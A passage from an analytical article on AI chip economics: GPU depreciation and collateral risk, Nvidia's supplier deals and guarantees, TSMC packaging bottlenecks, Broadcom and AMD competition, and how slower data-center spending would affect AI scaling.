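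Researchers at Princeton think the chips wear out or become obsolete in about half the time assumed in the accounts. CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* attributes this to heat, electrical stress and the speed of newer products. Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the older H100, so a working H100 may cost more in electricity and cooling than its output is worth.

Nvidia replied in its November 2025 note that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they use the chips for that long. It also argued that owners can move older chips to easier work, and that updates to CUDA keep improving them.

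In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* proposed a sensible way to test whether older chips stay valuable, by checking whether companies are willing to pay good prices to rent them. The limited price data available at the time suggested that they weren't.

The same test gave a different result in 2026. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes an interview in which Stephen Balaban, who runs the neocloud Lambda, said he was renting out H100s at higher prices than before. He called the claim that GPUs have a three-year life "completely false" and said Lambda still had GPUs it had already fully depreciated. Balaban has an obvious interest in saying so, but rental prices are hard evidence of demand for the chips.

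He also attributed the higher prices to strong demand, which makes the chips' lifespan depend partly on the boom. When computing is scarce, customers will rent slow chips. If spending stopped as Goldberg predicts, they could choose the newest chips, and older ones would lose their value first.

### How one failure could spread

Lenders care about chip life because they often accept GPUs as collateral. According to SiliconANGLE, they consider how much cash a data center will generate and how much they could recover if the original customer left. A lender that expects GPUs to hold their value for five years will have too little collateral if the chips hold it for only three.

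Goldberg told Bloomberg that if you trace where the GPUs go, you end up among neoclouds and "all these electricity and property deals". He thinks trouble could start there, and said he could easily imagine that "some obscure company fails and that cascades down the rest of the supply chain". He also doubted that there would be enough electricity for all the planned data centers.

He did not spell out the steps, but one plausible sequence starts with a small developer that borrows money to build a data center and runs out before it gets a power connection. The neocloud that had leased the building can't deliver the capacity it promised, so its customer cancels. The neocloud misses its loan payments, and its lender seizes the GPUs and sells them. The sale pushes down the price of used chips, which lowers the value of the collateral behind other neoclouds' loans, and lenders become reluctant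 to finance more GPU purchases.

S&P Global was less worried, finding in 2026 that the AI buildout lacks the financing traits that made the dot-com buildout fragile. This is convincing for the largest buyers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could survive a bad investment in data centers because they have huge profits from other businesses, unlike most telecom companies of the 1990s. But their ability to absorb losses is shrinking, since three of the four spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026. The finding is less reassuring for neoclouds and AI developers, whose ability to pay depends much more on continued access to capital.

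Nvidia's guarantees make a small failure less likely to spread, because Nvidia would pay, but they also move the risk to Nvidia. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* compares Nvidia's position to that of Jay Cooke, a celebrated American banker who took on the financing of the Northern Pacific Railway in 1870. Cooke's bank failed in 1873 and set off a financial panic.

Nvidia is far stronger than Cooke's bank was. The $108.5 billion it had guaranteed is less than its current quarterly sales, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter. But it would probably have to pay on many of the guarantees at once, when its customers were in trouble and had stopped ordering chips. It would still owe its suppliers for parts it had ordered when it expected sales to keep growing.

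## What continued or slower spending would mean for chipmakers and AI scaling

Goldberg's case against Nvidia rests partly on supply. He thinks the company can't get enough chips made for its existing customers, as well as that customers might lose interest. The Wall Street Transcript headlined its May 31, 2026 interview with him "Nvidia Capacity Limits Create Opening for AMD and Broadcom". On this view, strong demand can help Nvidia's rivals more than Nvidia, because customers who can't get its chips buy someone else's.

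### Where manufacturing limits Nvidia

An AI chip passes through several factories. TSMC makes the processor on a silicon wafer and then usually joins it to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging (TSMC's version is CoWoS). The package sits on a substrate, a small laminated board that carries power and signals between it and the rest of the machine, and must then be tested. The slowest stage limits total output, so if TSMC can make ten million processors in a year but package only seven million, Nvidia can sell only seven million.

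Packaging has been one of the slow stages. According to I/O Fund's *Intel vs TSMC*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026, "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." Capacity was tight even though TSMC was already expanding it. The company expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, or about 19-fold in total.

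The limit at TSMC that Goldberg described in May 2025 was real, but the bottleneck soon shifted. On the May 11, 2026 episode of The Circuit, he and Bajarin discussed a more obscure one, a shortage of a hydrogen-bromine gas needed to make memory and advanced chips. The episode summary credits the point to Goldberg. The raw materials come from Israel and are refined in Japan, so trouble in either country could hold up production. But because the whole industry uses the gas, a shortage gives no one a reason to switch from Nvidia to AMD.

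The same problem weakens the argument about packaging. AMD and most companies that design custom chips also depend on TSMC, and Wei was talking about his customers in general. Rivals gain from the shortage only if TSMC gives them a larger share of its new capacity than they had before, or if they can have their chips packaged elsewhere. Intel offers one alternative, a packaging method called EMIB-T, but I/O Fund reports that both Google and Nvidia are exploring it.

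Nvidia has also been paying to remove the limits. In October 2026 it announced deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, which Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, put at billions of dollars. On November 17 Nvidia (2026) announced more:

- Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, with the full increase due in the third quarter of 2028.
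- SPIL will add packaging lines in Taiwan by mid-2029, with several billion dollars from Nvidia.
- Amkor is expanding in Arizona and South Korea under agreements from July and October worth nearly $3 billion, partly paid in advance.

These deals reduce the opening Goldberg sees for AMD and Broadcom. They make it harder for competitors to get the same capacity, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Locks In Supply Chain Capacity for AI Buildout Through Mid-2029* (2026). But much of the new capacity won't arrive until 2028 or later, so the rivals probably have at least another year in which some of Nvidia's customers are stuck waiting.

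### Does the supply argument replace the demand argument?

Goldberg seems to hold both worries. He raised them within about a month of each other in the spring of 2025, and he didn't drop the first when he began to stress the second. In November 2025, Asianet Newsable reported that he was apprehensive about how long customers could keep spending billions on Nvidia's chips. In a 2026 note on Broadcom, covered in Webull's *This Broadcom Analyst Is No Longer Bullish Despite Google Agreement*, he still doubted that companies could build every announced data center on schedule. That doubt fits either worry, since a shortage of chips or money could delay a data center.

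Weak demand and scarce supply can't both limit Nvidia's sales in the same quarter, but one can follow the other if the factories built to end a shortage open just as customers cut back. Kinsus's timetable leaves almost two years for demand to weaken. By then Nvidia will have paid for much of the capacity in advance, so the deals that address the supply problem Goldberg raises would leave the company more exposed if he is also right about demand.

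The two arguments also have opposite implications for owning AMD and Broadcom shares. The shares are good to own if Nvidia is short of supply, but not if customers are about to stop spending.

### Custom chips and Broadcom

Broadcom was Goldberg's top pick among chip stocks in May 2025. He told Sternlicht that the AI chip market was "very much a contest between Nvidia and Broadcom" and that investors had not fully understood Broadcom's side of it. He expected Broadcom to be central in helping Google, Amazon and Microsoft design and manufacture their own alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

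Hyperscalers design their own chips to avoid some of Nvidia's markup. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in its current quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St., so products it sells for $10 billion cost less than $3 billion to make. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip has to pay Broadcom and its own engineers instead, and those costs are much the same whether it makes ten thousand chips or a million, so custom chips suit only the largest buyers. By the end of November 2025, Goldberg was citing competition from Google's TPUs as a reason to sell Nvidia, Asianet Newsable reported.

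He nevertheless cut Broadcom from buy to neutral in early April 2026 or shortly before. According to Webull, he still considered Broadcom the leading competitor to Nvidia, and the company was on track for 60% revenue growth that year because of orders from Google and Anthropic. He was concerned that Broadcom, like Nvidia and AMD, was being drawn into "supporting the fundraising" for data centers under construction. He thought Nvidia had the bigger problem, but the cost of gigawatt-scale sites was putting the whole industry under pressure, now including Broadcom.

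Goldberg had criticized Nvidia for helping its customers pay, and he applied the same standard here to a company he liked. His position was also cautious by Wall Street's standards, since *Not One Analyst Rates Broadcom a Sell. What Are They Missing?* (Thoelcke, 2026) found no sell ratings on Broadcom that November.

Broadcom's business has supported his original enthusiasm. The company expects data-center revenue of $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon Downgrades Nvidia After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026). The forecast for all of 2027 is only slightly more than Nvidia's data-center revenue for its latest quarter, so "contest" still overstates Broadcom's position, but Broadcom is catching up, with its revenue expected to double in a year.

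Broadcom could also lose custom-chip work to other design firms even as the market grows. Google has been giving work to MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, which Richmond (2026) reported in *Wall Street Analyst* was eroding Broadcom's share. KeyBanc's analyst still thought Broadcom's AI revenue could reach $130 billion in fiscal 2027. Hyperscalers that learn to do without Nvidia can also learn to handle at least part of the design without Broadcom.

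### AMD and computing power per dollar

Goldberg downgraded AMD from buy to hold in September 2025, while praising the computing power its chips offer per dollar. Hold is his latest documented rating, although a May 2026 headline in The Wall Street Transcript names AMD as a beneficiary of Nvidia's limits.

A chip that does more work per dollar of its purchase price can still cost more to use, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $40,000 and does 100 units of work, while an AMD chip costs $24,000 and does 75. AMD's chip does 25% more work per dollar. Each chip also needs a share of a building, cooling, networking and electricity. If those cost $16,000 over the life of either chip, the full cost per unit of work is $560 for Nvidia and $533 for AMD, which reduces AMD's advantage to about 5%. If the customer's software also runs 10% slower than expected on AMD's chip,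 because programmers have spent years tuning it for Nvidia's, AMD's cost rises to $593 per unit, more than Nvidia's.

A shortage can make the AMD chip worth buying despite its slower software. Suppose the customer would have to wait a year for Nvidia's chip, and each unit of work brings in $250 a year. Accounting for the slower software, the AMD chip costs about $2,200 more than doing the same amount of work on Nvidia's, but it brings in almost $17,000 during that year. Many customers would buy the AMD chip and then go back to Nvidia when the wait ended.

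AMD's sales have grown in any case. In the interview that 24/7 Wall St. summarized, Rasgon described AMD's GPU sales as nearly tripling toward the low $40 billion range. He thought both AMD and Broadcom were taking real market share, with OpenAI, Meta and Google already spreading their orders among suppliers.

### Who gains and who loses

In the table below, only the last column comes from Goldberg. The other two are inferences from how each business works.

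| | If spending keeps growing | If spending slows | What Goldberg has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells whatever its suppliers can make | Orders fall, but it still owes suppliers and has guarantees to honor | Sell; supplier financing makes a downturn worse |
| Broadcom | Grows as hyperscalers use more custom chips | Depends on whether a few big customers keep their chip programs | Cut to neutral in 2026; Nvidia's leading competitor |
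| AMD | Picks up buyers Nvidia can't supply | Loses some of those buyers as Nvidia's queue shortens | Cut to hold in 2025; good computing power per dollar |
| TSMC | Gets work whichever designer wins | Has new factories with too little to do | Had no more capacity for Nvidia in May 2025 |
| Neoclouds | Rent out even their older chips | Rents fall while their debts stay the same | Trouble could start among them |

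In a slowdown, a rival's sales could hold up better than Nvidia's, or even grow. If customers spend $500 billion on AI chips one year and $400 billion the next, and Nvidia's share falls from 75% to 70%, its sales would drop by a quarter, from $375 billion to $280 billion. A rival whose share rises from 6% to 9% would sell $36 billion of chips, up from $30 billion. Broadcom is more likely than AMD to be that rival. A hyperscaler that has spent years designing a chip with Broadcom has good reason to keep using it when money is tight, but a customer that chose AMD because Nvidia had sold out would no longer have that reason.

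Neoclouds could struggle even if spending continues. Hyperscalers already charge much more than neoclouds for the same GPUs, according to the summary of a January 2026 episode by Bajarin and Goldberg, which suggests that customers value the services that come with them. In May the hosts discussed how neoclouds also own far fewer CPUs than hyperscalers do. AI agents need these ordinary processors to run the code they write. The summaries don't attribute either point to Goldberg in particular.

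Spending could also slow gradually. Panelists on CNBC's Halftime Report, which 24/7 Wall St. summarized in November 2026, argued that a gentler pace would lengthen the cycle and let the hyperscalers generate spare cash again. That would remove one of the pressures that might otherwise force a sudden stop. Slower spending might disappoint Nvidia's shareholders, but its customers would be more likely to survive and keep buying. Jassy says that Amazon's computing capacity is booked through 2029, though the value of an AI developer's booking depends on the developer's ability to pay.

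### What slower spending would do to AI scaling

Goldberg has said little about AI scaling, meaning whether bigger training runs will keep producing better models. He once asked Bajarin on their podcast whether Nvidia could extend its lead from training to inference, but that question was about who would sell the chips. The argument that follows isn't his.

Data-center spending could slow sharply without slowing AI progress by the same proportion, partly because each year's capex adds to the machines companies already have. The four biggest hyperscalers will have spent roughly $1.4 trillion on capex in the three years to the end of 2026. If they halved their spending in 2027, their suppliers would have a terrible year, but the hyperscalers would still add about a quarter to that total, and the newer chips would do more work per dollar.

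The other reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Epoch AI calls this software efficiency and measures it by how much less computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It has mattered a lot at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), said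 that outsiders had generally assumed the models took more computing power to train, and that many of the recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power.

Suppose the computing power used for training triples every year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Together they give a ninefold improvement each year, or 81-fold in two years. If computing power then stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, an 81-fold improvement would take four years, so progress would continue at half the speed.

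The example is too generous in treating the two sources of progress as independent. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. McCandlish himself says computing power remains an important foundation for AI research. Some algorithms also yield large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that couldn't afford bigger runs would miss such gains. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, but he is considering whether AI systems could speed up their own development, not what happens when funding runs out.

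Kaplan's data also include gains that don't show up in pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital, because reinforcement learning can improve a model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power. The claim about "most" Claude models also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov noted in a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

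The cause of a slowdown would matter as much as its size. If hyperscalers cut back because they had built enough, AI developers could rent chips more cheaply and run more experiments for the same money. If investors stopped funding the developers, as Goldberg fears they might in OpenAI's case, cheap chips would help less. A developer short of cash has to keep serving its paying customers, so it would probably cut the computing power it uses for research.
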